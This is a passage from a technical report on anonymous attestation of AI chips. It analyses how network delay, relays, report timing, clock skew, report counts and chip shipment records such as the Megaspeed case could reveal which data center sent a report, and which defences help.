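Even a loose bound on distance helps an observer who has only a few candidates. Suppose a verifier in northern Virginia knows a report came from one of the five largest sites and measures a round trip of 10 ms. Meta's site in Ohio, Amazon's in Indiana and Microsoft's in Atlanta are all within 1,000 km. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, about 1,200 km away, and Oracle's Stargate Abilene, about 2,100 km away, are too far to have replied over fibre in that time. The effective anonymity set falls from 4.8 sites to 3. If a second server in Chicago then measured 3 ms, the sender would have to be within 300 km of Chicago, and only Amazon's site is that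 close.

Each millisecond that the chip spends computing its answer adds 100 km to the distance bound, so slow cryptography can make the measurement useless. A reply that took as long as the 305 ms proof in *PIRANHAS* would place the sender within 30,500 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. Direct anonymous attestation could give a tighter bound, because the chip can choose $r$ and compute $E = g^r$ before the challenge arrives. It then only has to compute a hash, a multiplication and an addition while the verifier is timing it.

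PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which draws on a Reuters report, says the delay check in Nvidia's monitoring software can indicate which country a chip is in. It describes the check as about as accurate as IP geolocation, which estimates location from the IP address alone. These claims do not include a measured error in kilometres, and Nvidia's own announcement of the software does not mention delay. A country estimate would leave dozens of American sites as candidates, but it could identify the operator of the only large cluster in a small country.

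Requiring a location check conflicts with promising anonymity. If the verifier times the chip directly, it learns the chip's address and a bound on its distance. Sending the report through a relay to hide the address adds delay, which loosens that bound. A separate party could instead measure the location and tell the verifier only that the chip is in a permitted region, which reveals little if the region is broad. Based on the country shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a statement that a chip is outside China would reveal about 0.2 bits. But the party measuring the location still learns where the chip is, so the operator has to trust it not to disclose this.

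### A measured case: Ethereum

Researchers have measured how well network data identifies senders on a different system, the Ethereum blockchain. More than a million validators keep this shared ledger consistent by voting on new blocks, and their signed votes are also called attestations. Each validator has a public key, so everyone can see which validator cast a vote, but the network is supposed to hide which machine that validator runs on.

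Ethereum has too many votes for every machine to forward all of them, so it divides them among 64 channels, and a machine normally forwards the votes in only two. Each validator votes once every 6.4 minutes, each time in a randomly assigned channel. If a machine keeps sending one validator's votes from channels it doesn't normally forward, that validator is probably running on that machine.

Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024), in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, tested this with four listening nodes over three days in May 2024. Three of the nodes were in Amazon data centers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul, and the fourth was in Zurich. Each cost about $100 a day to run. They attributed a validator to a machine that served the usual two channels only if more than 87 per cent of the validator's votes they received from that machine came from outside those two channels. They also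 had to receive at least a tenth of the votes they expected from the validator in that time.

The nodes held sufficiently long connections to 4,372 machines, about half of those they could have reached. Heimbach and colleagues found validators on 52 per cent of these machines and concluded that 38 per cent had none. They found about 252,000 validators in total, but 17 machines had large and oddly mixed sets, which suggested that these machines belonged to services that deliver messages for other people's validators. Excluding those machines, they located 161,057 validators, more than 15 per cent of the network.

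They had no list of true locations to compare with, so they checked the results in three indirect ways. On 94 per cent of the machines, the validators seemed to have a common owner, judging by labels, payment addresses or consecutive ID numbers (a machine with a single validator passed automatically). About 10 per cent of the located validators appeared at more than one address, mostly within the same city, which could mean that their owners used several machines. Of the 794 machines where more than one listening node had found validators, the nodes agreed on the exact set for 762. This agreement is limited evidence, because all four nodes applied the same rule and could have made the same mistake. Together, though, the checks make it unlikely that most of the attributions were wrong.

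About 90 per cent of the located validators ran on cloud providers, including 19 per cent in Amazon's data centers. For those, the address identifies the provider, which knows its customer but may not tell anyone else.

Heimbach and colleagues suggest several defences. A machine can serve all 64 channels, which defeats the method completely but requires much more traffic. An owner can spread a validator's votes over several machines. A group of $k$ machines can also agree to pass on one another's messages, so that an observer can identify the group but not the machine within it. This last defence requires trusted partners, which Heimbach and colleagues expect small participants to have trouble finding. AI operators would have to find such partners among their competitors.

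No one seems to have independently replicated the result. *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (2026), a paper on the cryptocurrency Monero, cites it as related work but does not repeat the experiment. The fixes are still experiments and proposals. *Techreport* (2026) describes a trial in which ten validators on an Ethereum test network sent their messages through Tor, a network that passes encrypted traffic through several volunteer machines. This added 614 ms on average. *eth-netpriv-map*, a catalogue of privacy designs for Ethereum, lists two-step relays as still in development. In *The Extremely Lean Chain*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes a redesign whose advanced versions would make validators anonymous again. The wider set of upgrades could take around four years, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin proposes ‘Extremely Lean’ Ethereum* (2026).

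The 15 per cent figure does not carry over to AI clusters. The method works only because Ethereum's machines forward one another's votes. A chip would report to a verifier, which would see its address directly. Heimbach and colleagues could also collect a validator's votes over several hours because each vote named its validator. Anonymous attestations carry no such identifier unless the chips sign under a shared basename.

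Engineers had split Ethereum validators' votes into channels to save traffic, and the pattern of forwarding revealed the validators' machines without anyone breaking a signature. Chips in AI clusters would be as concentrated as the validators on Ethereum's largest machines, one of which hosted more than 19,000. Finding that machine's address located all of its validators, just as finding a campus gateway would locate every chip behind it.

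AI operators have one advantage over Ethereum validators, who have about four seconds to propose a block, so an extra 0.6 seconds matters to them. A chip that reports once a day could easily wait that long, unless the verifier is using the delay to check the chip's location.

### How a relay separates the address from the report

An ordinary relay might be able to read the reports it forwards. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard from January 2024, prevents this by encrypting the report for a gateway, a server that receives reports on the verifier's behalf. Applied to attestation, it would work as follows:

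1. The cluster's server encrypts the report with the gateway's public key, using fresh key material each time.
2. It sends the result to the relay over an ordinary encrypted connection.
3. The relay strips out anything that could identify the sender and forwards the rest over its own connection to the gateway.
4. The gateway decrypts the report, and the verifier checks the signature.
5. The verifier's answer returns by the same path, encrypted so that only the cluster's server can read it.

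| Who is looking | Sender's address | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Yes | Only its size and time |
| Gateway and verifier | Only the relay's | Yes |
| Sender's carrier | Yes | Only the size and time of traffic to the relay |
| Relay and gateway together | Yes | Yes |

Thomson and Wood therefore require that different parties run the relay and the gateway. A contract can forbid them from sharing records, but the cryptography can't prevent it. A government with power over both could demand the records and match them.

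The gateway can also identify an operator on its own by giving that operator a different public key from everyone else's. Any report encrypted with that key must be from that operator. To detect this, operators need some way to compare keys, such as a public list.

A relay does not hide delay. Thomson and Wood warn about this in the special case where the gateway rejects a request for having a wrong timestamp and the client immediately retries. The gateway can then time the round trip and may learn something about the client's location. In attestation, this could happen with every report, because the verifier sends a nonce and waits for it to come back. Suppose that takes 25 ms, and the gateway knows that its own round trip to the relay takes 5 ms. The other 20 ms put the chip within 2,000 km of the relay. To prevent this, the operator would have to delay each reply by an unpredictable amount.

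### Tokens from a separate checker

Privacy Pass puts the identifying check and the anonymous report in separate steps. Websites first used it to tell people from bots. Davidson and colleagues call the party that checks the device the "Attester", the party that signs tokens the "Issuer", and the party that accepts them the "Origin". For AI chips, the Origin would be the verifier.

The chip first identifies itself to the checker, possibly with an ordinary per-chip certificate. If the chip passes, the issuer signs a token without seeing what it signs. The cluster's server later gives this token to the verifier. The verifier can confirm that the issuer signed it, but cannot tell from the token which chip it was for, even with help from the issuer and the checker. In principle, chips that have only a per-chip identity could therefore report anonymously without new hardware. The checker could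 also be the separate party that measures location. Davidson and colleagues mention that it could verify a client's geographic region.

The server's address is still visible both when it collects a token and when it spends it. If one party plays all three roles and the server uses the same address both times, that party can link the two events. Davidson and colleagues say that checks that uniquely identify a device are not appropriate in this arrangement. Their warning would apply to Nvidia, as both vendor and verifier, if it issued tokens for use in its own service. With three separate parties, the checker may know the chip and the address, but it doesn't see the token that the verifier receives. The verifier still sees the server's address unless the server spends the token through a relay.

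Anonymity also conflicts with freshness. A cluster could collect tokens on Monday and use them on Friday, which would make the two steps hard to match by time. But a token from Monday shows only that the chip passed its check on Monday, and the operator may have changed the firmware since. The verifier can require a new token for each challenge, but the sender is then hidden only among the chips that started to collect a token between the challenge and the reply. With a few dozen sites, only one may be collecting tokens in those few seconds.

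Tokens are also easy to transfer. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many devices collect tokens and give them to one user to spend. An operator could use tokens from approved chips on behalf of chips that would fail the check. A chip's signature over the verifier's nonce is harder to misuse this way, but it needs hardware that supports anonymous signing.

### A relay with few clients

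Relays hide each sender among others, so they work poorly when there are few senders. Davidson and colleagues compare an anonymity set of two with one of $2^{32}$, about four billion. The verifier can't cryptographically link a token to its sender in either case, but with two candidates it can guess correctly half the time.

If the five largest sites all used the same relay, and each sent reports in proportion to its capacity, the network address would reveal nothing more about the sender. The effective anonymity set would be 4.8 sites, the same as when the observer knew only that one of the five had sent the report. If SpaceXAI and Oracle used one relay and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used another, seeing which relay a report came through would give the verifier almost exactly one bit of information about the sender. That would leave 1.27 bits of uncertainty on average, or an effective set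 of 2.4 sites. If each company ran its own relay, the verifier could identify the sender of every report.

The operators need to agree on one relay, although competition between relays would normally be a safeguard. Choosing a busy relay that millions of phones also use would not help much, because none of those phones could have signed for an AI chip. Thomson and Wood say that a relay that forwards more messages provides better privacy against someone who watches the traffic on both sides of it, but for attestation, only messages from other AI clusters would help.

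The relay's operator would also have a list of the reporting sites and could watch each one's traffic. A chain of relays under separate owners would reduce what each owner sees, but it would also give an observer more places to join. *Techreport* cites work by Sharma and colleagues on Dandelion, which passes a cryptocurrency transaction through several participants' machines before spreading it to the whole network. An attacker with 15 per cent of the machines could narrow the source of a transaction to the equivalent of about eight candidates on average. If AI operators relayed reports for one another, some machines in the chain would belong to the rivals they wanted to hide from.

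## When reports arrive

An ordinary relay passes each report on at once, so it hides the sender's address but not the time. If a report reaches the verifier at 14:03:07, and a carrier recorded encrypted traffic leaving one campus for the relay a few milliseconds earlier, the two records together identify the campus. In *Practical Traffic Analysis*, Mathewson and Dingledine leave fast relays out of their study of long-term attacks because timing and packet counts over a short period already seem enough to defeat them. A verifier without a carrier's help has less evidence, but it still sees when reports arrive, and clusters do not report at random times.

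### Habits that link reports

| Event | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Start-up | A burst of reports as servers switch on |
| Firmware update | Reports stop and resume, rack by rack, with new measurements |
| Maintenance | Part of a cluster goes quiet for a few hours, often on the same weekday |
| Outage | All of a site's reports stop together and later return together |
| Job start | A batch of reports, if someone checks the chips before giving them work |
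| Daily schedule | Reports at the same minute every day |
| Clock drift | A schedule that slides by a few seconds a day |

AI operators do not publish their attestation logs, so this table is an inference from how servers and attestation work.

Suppose one cluster always reports at 03:17 and no other cluster reports within half an hour of that time. The verifier can then link all of that cluster's reports without breaking any cryptography. The timing alone doesn't reveal who sent them, but if the verifier ever learns who sent one, it knows who sent them all.

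The habit can help an attacker even if it isn't unique. Mathewson and Dingledine call two messages linkable if they are more likely to have the same sender than two messages picked at random. They show how an attacker can sort messages into classes, for example by language, and analyse each class separately, so that messages in different classes no longer help hide each other's senders. If the 03:17 reports name a Blackwell chip and a certain firmware version, their sender can be confused only with other Blackwell clusters that run that version and report on a similar schedule.

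A missing report also reveals information. Suppose forty groups of reports arrive on a normal night, and one night the 03:17 group does not. The verifier now knows that one cluster stopped. If public records show a power cut at one campus that night, the verifier can probably attribute the 03:17 group's earlier reports to that campus. It can also rule out that campus as the source of the other 39 groups. Better signatures can't fix this, because a chip that is switched off can't sign anything. The verifier can't agree to ignore the gap either, because noticing missing reports is much of its job.

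### The intersection attack

An observer can combine several such events by keeping only the candidates consistent with all of them. This is called an intersection attack. The observer needs a series of reports from one unknown sender and outside knowledge of what each site was doing when the series paused, resumed or changed.

Suppose $n$ sites could have sent the series, and each wrong site fits any one event by chance with probability $q$. If the events are independent, a wrong site fits all of the first $k$ events with probability $q^k$, so the expected number of wrong candidates left is

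$$(n-1)\,q^k$$

As an illustration, take 64 sites and $q = 1/4$.

| Events | Wrong candidates expected | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.75 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 94% |

Each event provides $\log_2(1/q) = 2$ bits, and identifying one site among 64 takes 6 bits, so about three events are enough to identify the site. More sites would help only a little, since with 1,000 sites about one wrong candidate would remain after five events.

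The calculation depends heavily on independence. If every site installs the vendor's new firmware on the same night, $q$ is close to 1 and the event reveals almost nothing. Later events can also repeat information from earlier ones. Suppose a quarter of the sites fit the first event because they are on the same power grid, and each of those sites has a 90 per cent chance of fitting each later event. After four events, the expected number of wrong candidates is 11.5, compared with 0.25 if the events were independent.

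Correlation between sites may protect the site without protecting the operator. If a company does maintenance at all ten of its campuses on the same nights, an observer can't use those nights to tell the ten apart, but will eventually rule out every other site and so identify the company.

The attack also fails if the observer can't link the reports. Each event then gives a separate list of about 17 candidates (the true site and 15.75 wrong ones), and the observer has no reason to compare the lists, since each event could belong to a different sender. The strongest reason for operators to avoid recognisable habits is that they could let an observer link the reports.

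Mistakes are also a problem for the observer. If its records are wrong about the true site one time in ten, there is a 34 per cent chance that it will have ruled out that site by the fourth event. A careful observer would therefore lower a site's probability when an event doesn't fit, rather than rule the site out.

### Averaging over many rounds

A relay can make the matching harder by working as a mix, which forwards messages from several senders together and in a new order. An observer who watches a mix for long enough can still find out who is communicating with whom. *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (Danezis, 2003) shows how to do this with very little computation.

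In Danezis's model, a sender, Alice, writes to $m$ regular contacts, choosing one at random in each round. The mix collects $b$ messages per round, one from Alice and $b-1$ that go to recipients chosen at random from all $N$ people in the system. The observer can't tell which message is Alice's, but her contacts will turn up more often than chance would predict. An earlier attack by Kesdogan and colleagues exploited the same fact, but it required a search that grew exponentially with the number of messages, while Danezis's method requires only an average.

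For each round, the observer writes down a list of probabilities, with $1/b$ for each recipient of a message. Let $\bar{O}$ be the average of these lists over many rounds, $v$ the probabilities with which Alice chooses her contacts, and $u$ the probabilities for everyone else's messages. Since one message in $b$ is Alice's,

$$\bar{O} \approx \frac{v + (b-1)\,u}{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \approx b\,\bar{O} - (b-1)\,u$$

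For Alice's contacts to stand out from the noise, Danezis requires $m < N/(b-1)$. The number of rounds $t$ that the observer needs is

$$t > \left[\, m\,l \left( \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,(b-1)} \right) \right]^2$$

where $l = 2$ gives 95 per cent confidence about whether someone is a contact and $l = 3$ gives 99 per cent.

In attestation, every report goes to the same verifier, so only the sender is unknown. Mathewson and Dingledine point out that the attack works in that direction too. Suppose an operator's reports carry a rare firmware version, so the verifier can recognise them. To make its reports harder to trace, the operator sends one combined report each night from one of its three campuses, chosen at random. The report goes through a mix that waits for sixteen reports, and there are 64 sites in all. A carrier tells the observer which sites sent something to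 the mix each night.

Here $m = 3$, $b = 16$ and $N = 64$. The attack is possible because $m$ is below its limit of 64/15, or about 4.3. Each of the operator's campuses should appear on the lists an average of 0.57 times per night, and any other site 0.23 times. According to the formula, the observer needs 33 nights to identify the campuses with 95 per cent confidence and 74 nights for 99 per cent. Rotating among three campuses therefore delays identification by a month or two.

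Danezis's model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that the observer already knows how everyone else behaves. Mathewson and Dingledine removed many of these assumptions and simulated the results. Their observer learned the background traffic by watching, and Alice could send several messages in a round or none. In the simulations with more elaborate mixes, she had 32 contacts among 65,536 possible recipients, and other people sent about 125 messages a round. The attack still worked in many settings, although in some it had not succeeded after a million rounds. The attack was hardly any slower when the observer saw only 70 per cent of the traffic entering and leaving the system.

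These were simulations of anonymous email. With AI clusters there would be a thousand times fewer candidates, and the simulations of Danezis's original model confirmed that having fewer candidates makes the attack faster. However, the attack fails if Alice sends the same number of messages in every round, forever, because the observer then never sees the system without her. A data center could easily do this, though few people could send email that way.

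### Clocks that run fast or slow

No two computer clocks run at exactly the same speed. A clock's skew is how much faster or slower it runs than true time, usually given in parts per million (ppm). A clock that is 50 ppm fast gains 50 microseconds every second, or 4.3 seconds a day.

*Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) showed that an observer can measure a computer's clock skew over the internet. Many computers put a timestamp in every packet they send, so the observer can compare the sender's clock with its own. For 38 days, Kohno and colleagues followed 69 seemingly identical PCs in a university laboratory. The skews ranged from about −6 to 49 ppm, and most hardly changed. The largest difference between a machine's estimates from different days averaged 0.71 ppm across the PCs. Only some of the PCs were easy to tell apart this way. One laptop gave nearly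 the same skew from homes, libraries and campuses on both coasts of North America.

They estimated from two hours of traffic on a major internet link that an observer who only listens could learn at least six bits of information about a machine. Six bits would be enough to pick one of 64 equally likely sites, but this estimate doesn't show that skew can identify a data center. The machines on that link were varied, and the observer would need to know in advance the skew of a server at each site. Each large site also has thousands of servers.

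Later measurements were less favourable to the attacker. In *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, Polčák and Franková (2014) monitored the traffic of their faculty in Brno. On one afternoon they detected 646 machines, and 223 of them had a skew within 1 ppm of zero, so an attacker could not tell those machines apart by skew. They attribute this to time synchronisation, in which a computer regularly corrects its clock against a reference server. In 2005 these corrections usually did not affect the timestamps in packets, but by 2014 they did on Linux machines. Polčák and Franková still consider the method feasible in small networks whose users take no precautions.

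A relay blocks the packet timestamps because it makes its own connection to the verifier, but it does not remove a time written inside the report. In *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, Zander and Murdoch (2008) used the time that web servers include in their replies, which counts only whole seconds but passes through the Tor network intact. By timing their requests to arrive just after the clock ticked, they made skew estimates up to a hundred times more accurate for such coarse clocks. The easiest remedy for attestation is to leave the time out of the report, since the nonce already shows that the report is fresh.

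The timing of reports can reveal a server's clock skew even if the reports contain no timestamps. If a server sends a report every 24 hours by its own uncorrected clock, and that clock is 50 ppm fast, each report will arrive 4.3 seconds earlier in the day than the last. *Communication Security in the Internet of Vehicles based Industrial Value Chain* (2023) uses this effect to recognise the control units in a car. In its experiment, the drift of nine kinds of periodic message showed which of three units had sent each one. Synchronising the server's clock would hide the drift, but adding a few seconds of random delay would not hide it for long, because only the drift accumulates from day to day.

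Heat also changes a clock's speed. In *Hot or Not*, Murdoch (2006) used this to find the address of a hidden service, a website that conceals its location behind Tor. He alternated between downloading a large file from the site for two hours and leaving it alone for two hours. The downloads warmed the server by 1 to 1.5 °C, which changed its clock speed by an amount he could measure from another computer. An attacker could therefore make a hidden website busy and idle in a chosen pattern, and check which suspected machine's clock followed that pattern. Murdoch estimated that this method would transmit two to eight bits an hour. Each bit works like an event in the intersection attack with $q = 1/2$, so eight bits, which would take one to four hours to send, would leave an expected 0.25 wrong candidates out of 63.

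He tested this on a private copy of the Tor network, with ordinary PCs. The attack would be hard to repeat on an AI cluster because the attacker has to heat the server through the anonymous channel, and a chip produces almost no heat when it signs one challenge. The suspected machines must also answer requests for the time from strangers, which a server inside a cluster has no reason to do. A large training job does produce heat, so a verifier with access to a precise, uncorrected clock might detect when one starts. Careful synchronisation and reports without timestamps would probably make clock skew the least useful of the timing clues.

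### Fixed times, delays and dummies

The most effective defence against identifying sites by their reporting habits is for all sites to report on the same schedule. The verifier could publish a single nonce for everyone at noon, and each site's server could collect its chips' signatures and send them at one o'clock. Start-ups, updates and job starts between reports would then not affect the arrival times. The verifier could choose the hour at random each day, as long as it challenged everyone at once. Two clues would remain, because a site that was down at noon would be missing and the total number of reports would still change.

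Random delay protects a site less if the verifier can link that site's reports. Suppose 64 sites each report once a day, 22.5 minutes apart, and a relay holds each report for a random time of up to an hour. A single report could then have come from any of two or three sites. But if the verifier can link one site's reports, it can average their arrival times. After 30 days, the average would be accurate to about three minutes, which is enough to tell neighbouring sites apart. The delay has to be long compared with the gaps between senders, or the operators have to make sure that nothing else links their reports.

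Mathewson and Dingledine conclude from their simulations that a mix needs highly variable delays, because these spread each message over several rounds and make dummy messages more effective. They found that people who send at intermediate rates are the most exposed, while those who send very rarely or almost always are comparatively safe.

If a mix waits for a fixed number of reports, say sixteen, an attacker can supply fifteen and know that the other one is the target's. Anonymous attestation makes this harder if the mix can check signatures, because outsiders can't produce valid reports, but a rival with its own cluster could. The company that runs the mix could also isolate a report by holding back everyone else's.

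Dummy reports are packets that look like real reports to anyone watching the network. The verifier decrypts them and finds no valid signature, so they protect only against carriers and others who watch traffic in transit. If a site sent extra reports with valid signatures, the verifier would count chips that don't exist. In the simulations, a random number of dummies slowed the attack but didn't necessarily stop it. A constant stream is better, with each server sending one fixed-size packet every hour. The packet contains a report if the server has one and random data if it doesn't, so the traffic looks the same whatever the cluster is doing.

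### The price of hiding the time

In 2018 Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved a general limit on such defences, which they called the anonymity trilemma. If an observer can watch the whole network, a system can't have strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic all at once.

For example, if 64 sites send daily reports at evenly spaced times and the relay holds each report for up to 12 hours, half of the sites will have sent something in that time and could be the source. If each site instead sends a packet every hour, at its own minute, and 23 of every 24 packets are dummies, the relay can reach the same number by holding packets for up to half an hour, but the sites send 24 times as much traffic.

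For ordinary users, the traffic is often the harder part. Mathewson and Dingledine suspect that most people would find heavy use of dummy traffic too cumbersome. It would be much easier for AI operators. If a packet took up 5 kilobytes, which is only a guess, a site with a million chips could send one per chip every hour at 11 megabits a second, which is less than many home internet connections can carry.

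How long a report can be delayed depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. If the purpose is to notice that chips have left a country, a day-old report is nearly as good as a new one. A location check based on network delay can't go through a mix at all. Reports from Nvidia's daily integrity checks could probably spend an hour or two in a mix, but when a verifier checks a single site on demand, the timing of the report identifies the site.

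Limits on training are more demanding. In Gloria Z's example, diverting 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data center takes about 100 days to reach the draft treaty's threshold, so a day's delay would hardly matter. Diverting all 10,000 GPUs would take 28 hours, and a cluster with a million such GPUs would take 17 minutes. A report that spends hours in a mix would arrive too late to help anyone stop that last run, although it could still serve as evidence afterwards. A daily report would arrive too late even without a mix.

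### The limit on any mix

A mix can hide a report only among the senders who used it. If $n$ operators take part, the observer's uncertainty about the operator can never exceed

$$H(\text{operator}) \le \log_2 n$$

however long the mix waits and however it reorders the reports. The pool mix of Serjantov and Danezis had 10,001 candidates only because every message had a different sender. With reports from 22 operators, the candidates would have been 22 operators at most. Dummies made by the mix itself would not add any, since nobody could mistake the mix for the owner of a cluster.

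Suppose the five largest sites each send one combined report a day through a mix. A one-day batch contains five reports and leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty about who sent any one of them. A one-week batch contains 35 reports but leaves the same uncertainty, because they all come from the same five sites.

This makes the delay less of a problem than the trilemma might suggest. If all the operators report in the same slot, the mix only has to wait for the last report, which may take a few minutes. It then hides each operator among all its rivals, which is the most any mix could do, but there are only a handful of them.

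## How many reports arrive, and what shipment records add

In the last example, each of the five sites sent one combined report a day. If every chip sends its own report instead, a mix can reorder the reports but can't change how many there are. The verifier can count them, so a site of unusual size stands out.

### From a count to a fleet

Suppose forty sites are equally likely to have sent a batch of reports. Each chip reports once a day, and the batch contains 100,000 reports. If only three of the forty sites have about 100,000 chips, the anonymity set falls from forty sites to three. Counting the reports has given the verifier 3.7 bits of information about which site sent them.

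Broken chips add little uncertainty to the count. If each chip has a 1 per cent chance of being out of service on a given day, independently of the others, a site with 100,000 chips sends about 99,000 reports a day. On 95 days in 100, the number is within 62 of that. A site with 100,500 chips sends about 99,495, so the verifier can tell the two sites apart from one day's reports. In practice, chips often fail together, and if whole racks of 72 go down at once, the spread is more than eight times as wide and the verifier has to compare counts from several days.

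To identify a site from the size of a batch of reports, the verifier also needs to know how many chips each site has, and public estimates are rough. Epoch AI's estimates have a margin of error of a factor of 1.4, so a batch of 100,000 reports could come from any site with a public estimate between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips. An observer with exact sales figures could narrow that range considerably.

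### Subtracting one total from another

Operators could pool their reports so that the verifier sees only the total, much as the devices in *PIRANHAS* merge their proofs. This hides each site's size as long as no site changes. When a site opens or closes, the verifier can work out its size from the difference between yesterday's total and today's, a method statisticians call differencing.

The table shows a hypothetical pool of three million chips.

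| What happens between two daily totals | Before | After | What the verifier can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A opens with 100,000 chips | 3,000,000 | 3,100,000 | A has 100,000 chips |
| Site A opens, and site B closes with 40,000 chips | 3,000,000 | 3,060,000 | A has 60,000 more chips than B had |
| The same changes, with separate totals for new and old chips | 2,000,000 new; 1,000,000 old | 2,100,000 new; 960,000 old | A has 100,000 chips and B had 40,000 |

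In the first case, the verifier can identify whose chips they are from the news that A has opened. The second case protects both sites, because the verifier knows only that $a - b = 60{,}000$. A could have 70,000 chips and B 10,000, or A 300,000 and B 240,000.

This protection is easy to lose. If trade records suggest that B had between 35,000 and 45,000 chips, A must have between 95,000 and 105,000. If B closes a day later than A opens, the daily totals reveal both sizes. In the third case, all of A's chips are new and all of B's are old, so each change appears in a different total.

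Random failures don't hide much either. If 1 per cent of chips are out of service each day, independently of each other and of the day before, two daily totals would differ by more than about 480 chips by chance only one time in twenty. A cluster of a few hundred chips could therefore be added or removed without anyone noticing, but a whole campus could not.

Operators in the pool can also use subtraction to learn each other's chip counts. If a pool of two publishes its total, each operator can subtract its own count to get the other's. In a pool of five, any four could work out the fifth's count by sharing their own.

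### Old chips and new ones

A verifier almost always learns a chip's generation, because it has to compare the chip's firmware measurements with reference values for that model. The mix of generations in a batch then helps identify the site that sent it. If a site can have any mix of three generations, and the observer rounds each share to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible mixes. If all 66 were equally likely, the mix would reveal about 6 bits, enough to pick out one of 64 equally likely sites. In practice it would reveal less, because many sites were built all at once with a single generation.

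The date of a new chip generation's first report can reveal more. Suppose three of forty sites have the new chip in its first month and thirty have it a year later. A report from that chip reveals 3.7 bits about which site sent it in the first month, but only 0.4 bits a year later. New firmware leaks information in the same way, but it can spread in a week, while some operators wait months for new chips because supply is limited.

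Trade records can show who received a new generation of chips early. In November 2025, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors into Malaysia. They were then the most advanced AI chips on the market, according to *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. If a verifier had received its first GB300 reports from Malaysia that winter, anyone with those import records would have had an obvious candidate for the sender.

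### Who holds the records

| Record | Who can see it | When | Does it name the final user? | How to keep it confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's sales ledger | The vendor, and investigators who demand it | At the sale | Often not; it may name only a server maker or distributor | Private unless the vendor or an authority discloses it |
| Distributor's invoice | Buyer and seller, and investigators | At the sale | It names the buyer, who may resell or rent out the chips | Private, usually under contract |
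| Export licence | The exporter and the licensing authority | Before shipment | Usually, as the applicant declared it | US law restricts disclosure, but officials or Congress can release it |
| US vessel manifest | The public | Soon after the ship arrives | It names the importer or consignee, who may not be the user | The importer can ask Customs to withhold its name |
| Foreign customs records | Often anyone who pays a trade-data company | Sometimes within weeks | Usually only the importer | Depends on the country |
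| Customer-concentration disclosure | The public | After the quarter or year ends | No; the company can leave customers unnamed | The company already omits the names |

The last of these comes from financial reports. Listed US companies must disclose when one customer accounts for 10 per cent or more of revenue, but they don't have to name the customer, which may be a server maker that sells to many operators. Nvidia's geographic revenue figures may not show where its chips go, because they are based on the customer's billing location, as Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) points out.

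An export licence may be the most useful record because the authority has it before the chips leave. Outsiders normally can't see it, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee has released records of approvals to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

Authorities will soon have more of these records. The US rule of November 2026 adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Overseas data centers that serve customers in certain countries, including China, must also identify their end users.

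US import records are easier to see but also easier to keep confidential. Under the statute on GovInfo, the public can see the names and addresses of the importer and the shipper unless the importer has filed a certification claiming confidentiality. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, a certification lasts two years from the date Customs receives it, and the importer should apply to renew it at least 60 days before it expires. During those two years, the press may copy the information but not publish it. Shippers can make a similar request for exports.

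A certification hides names, but the general character of the cargo stays public. International Trade Today reports that trade-data companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius often use the manifests. An importer that files late should therefore assume someone already has its earlier records.

These rules apply to ships. The statute also mentions aircraft, but a federal appeals court held that only vessel manifests are open to the public, according to Justia's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). Advance data on air, truck and rail cargo is generally exempt from disclosure, according to *Maintaining vessel manifest confidentiality* by the logistics company C.H. Robinson. An importer that flies its servers into the United States can therefore stay out of the public manifests without filing anything. US confidentiality does not affect the other country's customs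 records.

### What the vendor knows and an outsider can only estimate

A vendor knows which chips it made and who first bought them, but the first buyer isn't always the operator. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. To find the operator, the vendor may need invoices from every company in between.

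Investigators can demand shipment records. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). A state with this power could compile more complete records than the vendor has. If the number of anonymous reports in a batch was within a few per cent of the number of chips one customer had bought, and no other customer had bought a similar number, the state could probably identify the owner.

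An outsider's estimates are much less precise. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Thairath Online. Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports a later estimate by the technology publication The Information that the company's network had moved about 240,000. The two figures may cover different companies and periods, but an outsider who knew only these estimates could not rule out Megaspeed as the source of a batch of any size between 136,000 and 240,000 reports.

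### Two cases

The best-documented attempt to trace AI chips through trade records involves Megaspeed. It used no attestation reports, but it shows how much outsiders can learn about a fleet.

The New York Times published the first detailed account in October 2025, and ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces much of it. The reporters began with ImportGenius shipment records, which listed the buyer as Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, and the main seller as Aivres, a California company. Company records then linked Speedmatrix to Megaspeed, and the data firm WireScreen identified Aivres as a subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur. Finally, the reporters visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than thirty people. They found that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products in about a year.

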